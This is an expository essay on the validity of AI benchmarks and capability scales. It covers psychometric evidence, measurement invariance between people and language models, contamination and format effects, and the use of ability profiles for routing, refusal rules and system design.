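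Psychologists collect several kinds of evidence on whether a scale measures the ability it is named after, because no single check is enough. The table applies four of these kinds to an imaginary reasoning scale for language models.

| Evidence | Question | A result that would count against the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover reasoning as a whole? | Every item is a number series, and none needs deduction or planning |
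| Criterion | Do scores predict an outcome outside the test? | High scorers make as many mistakes on tax forms as low scorers |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other measures of reasoning? | Two reasoning tests rank the same models in different orders |
| Discriminant | Do scores agree less with measures of other abilities? | The scale agrees as well with a vocabulary test as with another reasoning test |

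Content evidence requires a definition, because nobody can judge whether items cover reasoning without deciding what reasoning includes. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The designers relied entirely on easily available data for 12% of the benchmarks, and they drew at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks for only 17%.

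Convenient test items can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. The American mathematics contest AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A language model's score on AIME questions doesn't predict how well it will handle large numbers. Zhou and colleagues looked for the same kind of fault in 20 benchmarks and found that none was both sensitive and specific.

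Criterion evidence is scarcer, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers offered some evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

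Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergent and discriminant evidence by testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. The remaining reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly, which is convergent evidence. But they often agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks, so the discriminant evidence was missing.

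They found the same pattern in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one Rasch model with a single shared ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compared how well the two models predicted withheld answers. Separate abilities raised the AUROC by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. Two reasoning benchmarks therefore had no more in common than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did.

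The method can detect separate abilities in at least some cases. Models score higher on refusal benchmarks for declining harmful requests and lower on over-refusal benchmarks for declining harmless ones. Modelling separate abilities for those pairs of benchmarks raised the AUROC by 0.062. This separation is easy to detect because models that score high on one kind tend to score low on the other. Reasoning and knowledge tend to rise together as developers build better models, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks. Their result is a good reason to distrust separate claims about reasoning and knowledge based on current benchmarks, but the two could still be distinct abilities.

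They also found that BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to measure the wrong thing. One item says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that it can't be known from the text. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The accuracy rankings on BBQ agreed more closely with those on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, and the average correlation was 0.15 higher.

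### What a claim about reasoning commits someone to

When two reasoning tests give conflicting results, one of them may be faulty, or their designers may have meant different things by "reasoning". To deal with this problem, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that researchers place each construct in a nomological network, a stated set of relations between that construct, other constructs and things that people can observe. The network gives the construct its meaning, and observations can show that the stated relations are wrong.

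Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that claims about the capabilities of language models need such a network. The procedure has four steps:

1. State the network. For reasoning, this could be the part of CHC theory that links it to tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and to other abilities such as working memory.
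2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task. Check its content, its agreement with other benchmarks for the same task, and its ability to predict outcomes outside the test.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and check whether it correlates with other abilities as the network predicts. It should rise with working memory, for example, but be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
4. If the data conflict with the network, revise the benchmarks or the network and repeat.

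Freiesleben prefers this network account to Borsboom's realist one, on which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as adding numbers, and nothing as broad as reasoning. A network doesn't require finding a mechanism for a broad ability. Evaluators can also test a network more easily on software than on people, because they can give one language model hundreds of benchmarks.

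The correlations required in step 3 may be too easy to obtain. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a new benchmark called "IntelliBench", whose designers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. But all the scores might reflect how much computation developers used for training. A successful prediction is strong evidence for a theory only if it would probably have failed if the theory were false. Since nearly all benchmark scores correlate positively, a positive correlation between reasoning and working memory is a weak test.

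The prediction that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence is riskier and, for the same reason, would probably fail. Freiesleben admits that when a prediction fails, it is unclear whether the benchmark or the network is wrong, and would usually suspect the benchmark first. This is sensible while benchmarks are poor, but it lets researchers protect a favourite network indefinitely. They could guard against this by stating in advance which results would make them change it. Freiesleben accepts that the human network might also be wrong for software, but would still start from CHC theory because readers understand "reasoning" in its human sense.

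*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim instead of the construct. It criticizes the use of narrow tests, such as graduate-level exam questions, to support grand claims about general reasoning. Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, reduces the paper's framework to three questions: what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. For example, a high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems can't support a claim about a broad capability that also requires common sense and adaptability.

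The evidence a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond the test. "This model would answer about 90% of questions like these" needs only a representative sample of questions. "This model can fill in tax forms" also needs criterion evidence. "This model reasons well" needs a nomological network, which is an account of what else a good reasoner should be able to do. Freiesleben notes that Salaudeen and colleagues include such networks for complex constructs, so the two approaches are largely compatible. The claim-centred approach is more practical for most evaluations, because many useful claims are narrow enough to need no theory of reasoning.

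### Testing the items of an instrument

Few researchers have put an AI evaluation through the item-by-item checks that are routine for psychological tests. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) applies them to an instrument with 54 items, six for each of nine dimensions, such as memory integration and hallucination control. A language model, DeepSeek-Chat V3, rates an AI system's answer to a scenario from 1 to 5 on every item. Each of the 1,774 observations in the latest version's sample is a rated answer, not a separate AI system.

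Doleh and colleagues first checked whether the six items in each dimension rise and fall together. Their measure was Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, its standardised form is

*α* = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Alpha ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 across the nine dimensions, above the usual minimum of 0.70. With six items per dimension, those two values correspond to average correlations between items of 0.36 and 0.66. All but one of the 54 items loaded at least 0.40 on the factor for their dimension.

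It took seven rounds of revision to get there, and Doleh and colleagues sorted the faults they found into five kinds:

- **Ceiling or floor compression:** nearly every answer gets the same high or low rating, so the item can't separate them.
- **Construct drift:** the item measures something close to the intended property, as when a question about memory mostly picks up clear writing.
- **Proxy-formula failure:** a simple count or ratio is a poor substitute for the property. Counting words such as "perhaps", for instance, would be a poor measure of justified caution.
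- **Condition confounding:** the rating depends on the test conditions. One group of items penalised systems for not using tools in trials where the researchers had given them none.
- **Fundamental construct mismatch:** the item belongs to a different construct. An item on hallucination control asked whether answers named their sources, while the other five concerned how well answers expressed uncertainty. It is still the one item below 0.40, at 0.315, after several redesigns.

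The list is probably more useful than the instrument, because the statistics mainly show that one language model rates related items consistently. A rater biased in favor of an answer may give it high marks on everything, which also raises alpha. The factor analyses fit each dimension separately, so they can't show that the nine dimensions are distinct. In an early version, the average rating rose from about 4.1 for simple scenarios to 4.5 for complex ones. Doleh and colleagues take this as a sign that the method responds to complexity. But harder tasks should lower scores on a measure of performance, so the rater may have favored the longer or more elaborate answers that complex scenarios tend to produce.

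Scoring is even harder for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions instead of answering one question. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Such a correction can matter a lot. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of attempts. Even if they decide independently of each other, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 85% of the time, Cohen's kappa, a common corrected measure, is

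(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

A kappa of 0.17 is close to chance, even with 85% agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so 26 out of 55 isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Raters can also agree perfectly about a bad task. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, presumably because the right response to those requests was to change nothing.

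Caban argues that such faults multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of the valid signal, the simulated users 80% and the scoring 75%, at most 42% is left. The warning is reasonable, but the numbers are hypothetical. Caban presents the formula as a rough bound, not a theorem. He applied it to five real benchmark set-ups but could not quantify the scoring step for any of them.

### The same score in different kinds of test-taker

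A scale can be valid for people and still give misleading comparisons between people and machines. Psychometricians call the missing condition measurement invariance. For a score *x*, an ability *θ* and a group *g*, it requires that

*P*(*x* | *θ*, *g*) = *P*(*x* | *θ*)

In words, once the ability of a test-taker is known, knowing which group the test-taker belongs to doesn't help to predict the score. In the simple linear model that Sühr and colleagues use,

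*x* = *c* + *λθ* + *e*

where *c* is a constant, *λ* is the item's loading and *e* is noise. If *c* is lower for machines, the item is harder for them at every level of ability. If *λ* is lower, the item tells testers less about a machine's ability than about a person's.

Sühr and colleagues tested whether a personality questionnaire measures the same traits in people and AI models. One item, which asks whether the respondent is inventive, should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. The item therefore can't measure open-mindedness in the same way in both groups. But differences between runs of a single AI model are mostly random variation in its output, so they are a poor match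 for differences between people. The result also concerns personality, so it doesn't show that ability tests fail in the same way.

Similar average scores cannot replace this kind of check. On a five-point personality scale, human averages are often near the middle. Questionnaires reverse some items, so that agreeing with "is talkative" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "is quiet" lowers it. A program that answers "agree a little" to everything scores 4 on regular items and 2 on reversed ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its average is 3, which looks like a typical human score.

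Ability tests are usually checked for differential item functioning, which occurs when an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Suppose a person and an AI system both have an ability of 1, measured on many items that are equally difficult for people and AI systems. The Rasch model gives the following chances of success on three kinds of item.

| Item | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for machines | Person succeeds | Machine succeeds |
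|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logic problem | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Counting the steaming mugs in a photograph | −2 | 1.5 | 95% | 38% |
| Multiplying two long numbers | 3 | −3 | 12% | 98% |

On a test with 80 logic problems and 20 counting items, the person would score about 78% and the machine 66%. If the tester replaced the counting items with multiplications, the person would score 61% and the machine 78%. We assumed the two are equally able, so the choice of these 20 items determines which looks better. Linking two tests through such items would also fail, because the conversion would depend on whether the tester used the items' difficulties for the person or for the machine.

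To find these items, testers match people and machines on a set of "anchor" items and look for other items on which the matched groups differ. But they must assume the anchors are fair. If every item in a test were equally biased against machines, the analysis would show no differential functioning, only a lower ability estimate for the machines. Anchors are harder to defend when comparing pupils with software than when comparing two groups of pupils, because little is known about which items are equally hard for pupils and software.

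The problem also affects comparisons between AI models. Sühr and colleagues point out that the MMLU knowledge test has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model further on legal texts can raise its total score, although nobody would call that an increase in general intelligence. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was stronger overall than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max but worse at perceiving colour, so adding colour questions would narrow its lead.

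Before the benchmark's designers added Astra, eight models had failed 461 of its 2,876 items, or 16%, in all three attempts. The designers take these shared failures as evidence of a common limitation. But wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, and some prominent benchmarks contain them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible, so a flawless physicist would probably score no more than about 84% on that set.

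### Giving human tests to machines

The program that Sanghi and Dowe built in 2003 to take IQ tests is the classic warning against using human tests on machines. According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), it was part of an undergraduate project and had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It handled a few common question types, such as completing a number series or adding letters to make words, and guessed on the rest. It still beat the human average of 100 on some tests, and did slightly better than people on the C-test, the letter series with calculated difficulty.

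Besold and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a test of intelligence. A test is sufficient if everything that passes it is intelligent, and necessary if everything intelligent passes it. The small program shows that IQ tests aren't sufficient for machines. They may not be necessary either, since an intelligent system might fail only because it can't read the test's instructions or symbols. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet explains why tests so easily fail to be sufficient. Developers can see what kinds of task a test contains, work out a general solution to each kind themselves, and write it into the program.

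Selecting items that machines find hard doesn't help. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. These puzzles separate people from current software, but reading them takes people hardly any thought, and designers have to replace them whenever software becomes able to solve them. Testers also can't rely on items that measure *g* well in people, because machines have been good at series completion, a very good measure of *g*, as well as arithmetic, a fairly poor one.

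These arguments are somewhat weaker than they were in 2012. The small program could only answer test questions, whereas language models also write software and prove theorems. A high test score is therefore less likely to come from a trick written for the test. But a human test can still leave out abilities that testers take for granted in people. For example, bar examiners have little need to check whether candidates invent court cases, because people qualified to sit the exam rarely do. Language models have done well on that exam, but Sühr and colleagues mention that a judge sanctioned three American lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

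Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the present practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. They still accept benchmarks for ranking AI models, but say that rankings stay stable across tests only when the models were trained on the same data, a condition that people and language models don't meet.

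Defenders of human tests can reply that what is hard for people is often hard for AI models too. There is little direct evidence on whether they make the same errors. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) reports that people's wrong answers were often the same as or very similar to the language models', even on questions that weren't meant to mislead. But the models were early ones, and this was an informal observation rather than a planned comparison.

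Better evidence comes from how models' success changes with task difficulty. On 17 of the 18 scales in the study by Zhou and colleagues, models succeeded less often as the demand level rose, even though the levels describe difficulty for people. METR also found that AI systems fail more often on software tasks that take experts longer, though the relation was weak for understanding videos. These results justify using human difficulty to predict where AI systems will fail, but they don't establish measurement invariance, because a strong overall relation can have large exceptions, such as the counting and multiplication items above.

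A blanket ban on human tests therefore goes too far. Researchers can use a human test to check whether a system can do a particular human task and to help decide where to look for weaknesses. Without further evidence, they can't use it to give the system an IQ, or any other score whose meaning depends on how abilities correlate in people.

### Changes in score without a change in ability

Even for a single AI model, a score can rise or fall while the ability stays the same. One cause is contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions but has memorized the answers to a random fifth of them. It will get that fifth right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 68%. A reader can't tell from the score that 8 of those points come from memory. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks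 or human exams, and this reuse makes contamination more likely.

Language models can also be sensitive to small changes in how a question is phrased. Sühr and colleagues cite a study in which changing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy on MMLU. Exams for people seldom ask the same question in several ways, because someone who understands one version will usually understand the others. For a language model, a score based on one version of each question depends partly on luck with the wording. Bean and colleagues recommend adding variations of the same question.

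The answer format of a benchmark can influence its scores more than the concept it is meant to measure. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which use three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program compares with a key, and free answers that a language model grades. Sharing a format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (0.275 against 0.138). When they combined the first two formats and compared them with grading by a language model, the effect of the concept disappeared. A "reasoning" score may therefore partly measure how well a model's style suits the grader.

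They also compared their rankings with those of HELM, an older evaluation project at Stanford. The average correlation was only 0.25 on four benchmarks that required models to write their own answers in an exact format, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. They think the likely reason is that HELM's testers first showed the models a few worked examples, which they themselves did not do. But only three models were in both datasets, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The comparison therefore suggests that instructions matter but gives little evidence of how much.

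### The model and the whole system

People rarely use a language model by itself. A product usually adds standing instructions, tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and software that feeds the tools' results back to the model and controls when the process stops. Developers often call this software a harness or scaffold. If a model multiplies long numbers correctly 60% of the time and a calculator raises this to 99%, the 99% describes how well the whole system works for a customer, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at arithmetic.

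Whether to measure the model alone or the complete system depends on the claim. A researcher who compares training methods needs to keep the tools and the harness the same, or remove them. A company choosing a product should test the complete system, since a weaker model with good tools may do better than a stronger one without them. Two published scores for the same model may differ only because the evaluators used different harnesses, so a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluators describe their set-up.

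Some agent tests also use another language model to simulate a customer. Caban cites a study of shopping tasks in which an agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' success with real users on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The errors were larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of standard American English. A gap of a few points between two agents is therefore weak evidence that one is better if their testers used different simulated customers.

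### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures on tasks that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Each prompt needs a single answer and no external tools or harness, so that the results reflect the model alone. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, published only about a fifth of the prompts, which limits contamination.

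They tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. When a family counted as solved only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and different versions, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in several attempts was enough, the five solved every family, so they could do every kind of task in the exam, but not every time. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict score was 80 percentage points.

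Part of the drop follows from the scoring rule. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. Explaining that difference doesn't require a separate ability called reliability. The strict score is still worth reporting, because someone who wants to automate a task needs to know how often the whole series will succeed.

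The percentages also don't show how often models fail on easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues started a family from a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and if the failure would surprise people. They deliberately chose items that are much easier for people than for machines, like the counting item in the worked example. The exam is therefore good at finding weaknesses but unsuitable for comparing the overall ability of people and machines.

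Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols. The consistency score therefore largely measures vision, and the gap would probably be much smaller without images in the exam.

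## Using the scales to design systems

A valid score showing that a system is weak at vision or reasoning may be all an evaluator needs, but a designer also needs to know what to change and what trade-offs the change would involve. A factor is therefore useful to a designer only if it is linked to something the designer controls, such as a component, the training data or the time the system has to answer.

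### Factors tied to modules

Engineers took up this problem at the Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) workshops, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held from 2000. NIST's *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop* lists the goals as discussing how to measure performance, evaluate intelligence and relate the two. Hernández-Orallo presented his inductive and deductive factors at the 2000 workshop, but its white paper started from the parts of a machine.

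Meystel drafted that paper, NIST's *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, with about 20 contributors. They wanted to help buyers choose between intelligent systems and builders choose components. Their simplest model of an intelligent system is a loop of six modules. One of their examples, a hotel climate system that learns what guests like, can illustrate the loop.

| Module | In the climate system |
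|---|---|
| World interface | Contact with the air in the rooms and with the guests |
| Sensors | Measure temperature and humidity |
| Perception | Turns the readings into a description, such as "this room is too humid" |
| World model | Stores what the system has learned about rooms and guests |
| Behaviour generator | Decides when to heat, cool or ventilate |
| Actuator | Runs the equipment, which changes the air and starts the loop again |

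The white paper also lists ten features of an intelligent agent. Such an agent uses knowledge to succeed at a goal. It records each experience as a situation, an action and the situation that followed, derives rules from these records and judges how desirable the results are. It has to generalise, because the computation would otherwise grow exponentially with experience. Goals form a hierarchy in which an action at one level becomes the goal of the next, more detailed level. For a delivery robot, "drive to the station" is one action in the day's plan and the goal of the part that picks the streets. Meystel left open an eleventh item, "Feature X", which concerns who sets the highest goal and whether a system can form its own goals.

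The engineers described performance and intelligence separately. The "vector of performance" contains the results that a specification requires, such as a temperature within a certain range. The "vector of intelligence" contains properties of the system itself, and the white paper suggests 25 of them. They include how far back the world model's memory goes and how many objects it can hold. They also include how far ahead the behaviour generator plans, how quickly it responds and how much detail perception takes into account.

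One reason for the separation is that a simple device can outperform an intelligent one. A thermostat may keep a room at the right temperature more reliably than a system that also adjusts the humidity and looks for patterns in the guests' behaviour. Intelligence is worth adding when designers can't list in advance the conditions that the system will meet. Performance also depends on luck and on the machine's body. A robot with large wheels may win a race over rough ground even if its planning is worse than the loser's. The white paper therefore accepts competitions as evidence of intelligence only if organisers repeat them and give the control systems identical bodies.

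Many of the 25 properties have proper units, but a system that plans ten seconds ahead isn't twice as good at planning as one that plans five seconds ahead. More can even be worse, since too many associations in memory slow the system down. The engineers needed a rule that connects such properties with success, which they compared to building codes that set the thickness of structural members based on the weight they have to support. With such a rule, a designer could look for the cheapest set of internal properties that achieves the required performance. The white paper doesn't supply one, and Meystel asked whether anyone had ever done this for a genuinely intelligent system. The white paper also warns that a list of a system's tools is little help in predicting its behavior, because much depends on how the tools are connected.

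Albus and Meystel (2003), in *Performance Measures for Intelligent Systems Measures of Technology Readiness*, announced a shift in the programme from the theory of performance measures to applications, especially technology readiness. NASA had developed a nine-level readiness scale for space equipment. At level 1, researchers have only reported basic principles. At level 6, they have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 9, the system has worked successfully in real missions.

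Madhavan and Messina's *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) 2006 Workshop* describes how the US Army tested whether an unmanned vehicle's navigation system had reached readiness level 6. The vehicle ran 646 missions covering about 560 km, and the testers recorded whether it completed each one and how far it drove autonomously. This is strong evidence about one system in one kind of job. But readiness is an ordinal scale of maturity, not intelligence, so an ordinary thermostat would be at level 9. According to NIST's *2012 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'12) Workshop*, the eleventh workshop concentrated on systems that closely combine computers with physical machinery, though its topics still included evaluating components for perception, planning and learning.

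### What designers can change in a trained network

Tying a factor to a module makes sense for a robot if engineers can replace its camera or planner. A language model has no known reasoning part that engineers could take out and improve. Its developers can change its size, training data, training method and computing time per answer, but each change can affect several abilities at once.

With a fixed budget of computation, developers can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) found that a larger model worked better for knowledge questions, while more data worked better for programming tasks. Part of this difference came from how much of the training data was relevant to each skill, but some remained when the proportions were comparable. The profiles of Zhou and colleagues also link knowledge to size, but they compare finished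 models that differ in many ways. The training experiments are better evidence that size and data cause the differences between skills, although they used programming as a stand-in for reasoning.

*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng et al., 2026) compared 81 base models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions scored significantly higher on 11 of 100 skills and slightly lower on three. Most of the 11 concerned following instructions. Arda and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

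### A choice between size and reasoning training

Suppose a hospital's AI model has an ability of 4 in both medical knowledge and logical reasoning on ADeLe-style scales. The hospital can pay for a larger model, which would raise knowledge to 5, or for more reasoning training, which would raise reasoning to 5. Staff use the model for diagnoses, which require knowledge at level 5 and reasoning at level 3, and for work schedules, which require knowledge at level 3 and reasoning at level 5.

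If success follows a logistic curve with a steepness of 1 for each ability, and the model needs both abilities, the two chances multiply. The present model's chance of a correct diagnosis is then 27% × 73%, or about 20%.

| Option | Diagnoses | Schedules | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Larger model | 37% | 24% | 30% |
| More reasoning training | 24% | 37% | 30% |

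The two options have the same average score on a benchmark with equal numbers of both tasks, so that score can't be used to choose between them. The profile shows that the better choice depends on the mix of tasks. If 80% of the tasks are diagnoses, the larger model succeeds 34% of the time and the model with more reasoning training 26%.

The hospital could also make the task easier. Zhou and colleagues suggest using profiles to explore the effects of lowering a task's demands as well as raising a system's ability. If a reference text lowered the knowledge demand of diagnoses from 5 to 3, the present model would succeed 53% of the time. This beats both kinds of training, provided that finding the right passage isn't itself difficult.

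The weak point of this calculation is the assumed gain of one level. A profile shows where a model falls short but not how much a larger model or more training would add. The result also depends on the ratings, where errors of one level are common. If diagnoses really required level 4 for both abilities, the two options would be equally good. Profiles of the strongest models are even less certain. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* shows profiles for 21 models, but some scores are extrapolations beyond level 5, the highest level in the ratings.

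### Choosing a model for each query

Designers can also use routing, which leaves the models unchanged and sends each query to the one most likely to answer it well. In the simplest version described in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), easy queries go to small, cheap models and hard ones to large models. Ability profiles could improve on this if models of similar overall strength are good at different things.

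Arda and colleagues demonstrated such a gain. A language model listed the skills needed for each of 9,523 benchmark questions, and the researchers grouped those skills into 100 broader ones. They then used the answers of 3,811 models to estimate each model's skills. For each of 1,905 new questions, their router chose the model with the highest predicted chance of success.

| Method | Correct answers |
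|---|---|
| Router using 100 skills | 65.7% |
| Choosing the model that did best on the ten most similar questions | 62.1% |
| Always using the strongest single model | 61.6% |
| Router using one general ability | 61.1% |

A general ability score ranks the models in the same order for every question, so a router that uses only that score always picks the same model. In a second trial, the skill router chose the model that needed the least computation among those with a predicted chance of success above 80%. It achieved 99.9% of the strongest model's accuracy with a quarter of the computation. The computation figure covers only answering the questions, not the resources needed to keep thousands of models available.

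The gain also depends on having data about similar questions. When Arda and colleagues left out one of their five benchmarks, a test of following instructions, routing on that benchmark got worse. They also found that on 38% of the new questions, the strongest model was wrong and at least one small model was right. This figure overstates the possible gain from routing, because with thousands of candidate models, some will guess correctly.

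Measuring separate abilities is worthwhile for a system designer only if it helps more than measuring difficulty alone. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested this for two proposed planning abilities, using a router that chose between ordinary step-by-step reasoning and a second strategy according to which ability a problem required. When the second strategy supplied a formal model of the problem, routing by ability raised success from 61.3% to 63.3%. Judged on accuracy and cost together, however, it was clearly better than only one of 51 settings of a router based on difficulty. With a different second strategy, it beat 34 of the 51. On one of the models, Gemma-4-12B, sending only the hardest problems to the formal strategy worked better than routing by ability (64.9% against 63.7%). Two abilities can therefore be distinct without helping a designer much more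 than difficulty does.

*RouteAlign* (2026) describes a way to combine the two. The method records each model's success rate for every capability at every level of difficulty. For a new task, it looks up the rates at the predicted difficulty and weights them by how much the task requires each capability.

### Refusing queries that will probably fail

A router only has to rank the models correctly, but a rule for refusing queries needs accurate probabilities. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs 4. If *p* is the chance of success, answering is worthwhile only when

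*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 80%. If the predicted chances are too high, the system will answer queries that it should refuse.

Zhou and colleagues propose refusal rules based on demand ratings but don't test them. They cite an earlier study in which a small language model learned to predict a larger one's failures and rejected nearly half of them. This shows that refusal can work, but the method didn't need a scale of abilities.

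Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports an accuracy of about 88% for the method with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This appears to be the AUROC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on familiar tasks. If so, the figure measures how well the predictor ranks questions, so a designer shouldn't expect 88% of its yes-or-no predictions to be correct.

### Diagnosing weaknesses and filling gaps

Microsoft also recommends comparing a model's profile with the demands of a task to find which abilities cause failures. A short test may be too imprecise for this. Arda and colleagues found that 20 adaptively chosen questions predicted a new model's benchmark scores about as well as 100 random ones. But even after 100 adaptive questions, the estimates of individual skills correlated on average only 0.53 with estimates from all 7,618 available answers. So 20 questions may be enough to choose between models, but 100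 are too few to decide which skill to train.

A diagnosis can also miss weaknesses that the test doesn't measure. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated 19,535 benchmark questions on eight dimensions, and no question reached level 5 on any dimension. Every question required language, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2. Good results on such a set are weak evidence that a system can handle work that involves demanding reading or writing.

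Zhou and colleagues suggest building purer tests by recombining questions from different benchmarks according to their ratings. This would take little work, but very few questions require only one ability, so designers will often have to write new ones. DeepMind's competition encouraged people to write new questions for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. Burnell and Kelly accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026.

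A new test can help designers diagnose a model's failures, as a winning hackathon entry for executive functions shows. In one game from zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the player can gather resources or use several turns to build a farm that produces them, and the goal changes midway. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake but kept building. From the record of the run, a designer can see that the model recognised the problem but didn't change its plan, which a score alone wouldn't show. There is no evidence yet, as zxsimon acknowledges, that success in these games carries over to practical work.

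### When the scale becomes a training target

A developer who trains a model to score well on a scale may raise the score without improving the ability. Abbood and colleagues, for example, found that training on one dataset of questions about time hardly helped with another of the same type. Their experiment used benchmarks as targets rather than ability scales, and a scale that draws on many benchmarks should be harder to exploit. But ADeLe's rubrics are public, so a developer could produce large numbers of training questions that fit them.

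Held-out questions, which developers can't see, are one defence. Burnell and colleagues require them in DeepMind's protocol. ARC Prize also scores its competition on a private set of puzzles. In 2025, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on the private set for ARC-AGI-2. Secrecy prevents developers from memorising the answers but not from adapting a system to the format. ARC Prize reports that the winner of the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 used a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The software around the model converts each game into Python variables, which may be good engineering but means that part of the score is due to the conversion.

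Testers can also change the test. GPT-5.5 did well on ARC-AGI-2 but scored almost zero on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that a high score on one version may not carry over to the next, although the newer test also requires different skills. Scores on a new test normally can't be compared with earlier ones. Scales with fixed descriptions of each level avoid this problem if testers can write new questions for the existing levels and rate them consistently.

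The strongest defence is to check scores against results in realistic work. NIST did this while developing standard tests for rescue robots. As Madhavan and Messina explain, emergency teams tried the robots at rescue training sites, partly to see how well the proposed tests matched the robots' intended work. AI developers could make the same comparison with projects they didn't use for training. If a model's planning score rises but it completes no more of those projects, the higher score is poor evidence of better planning.
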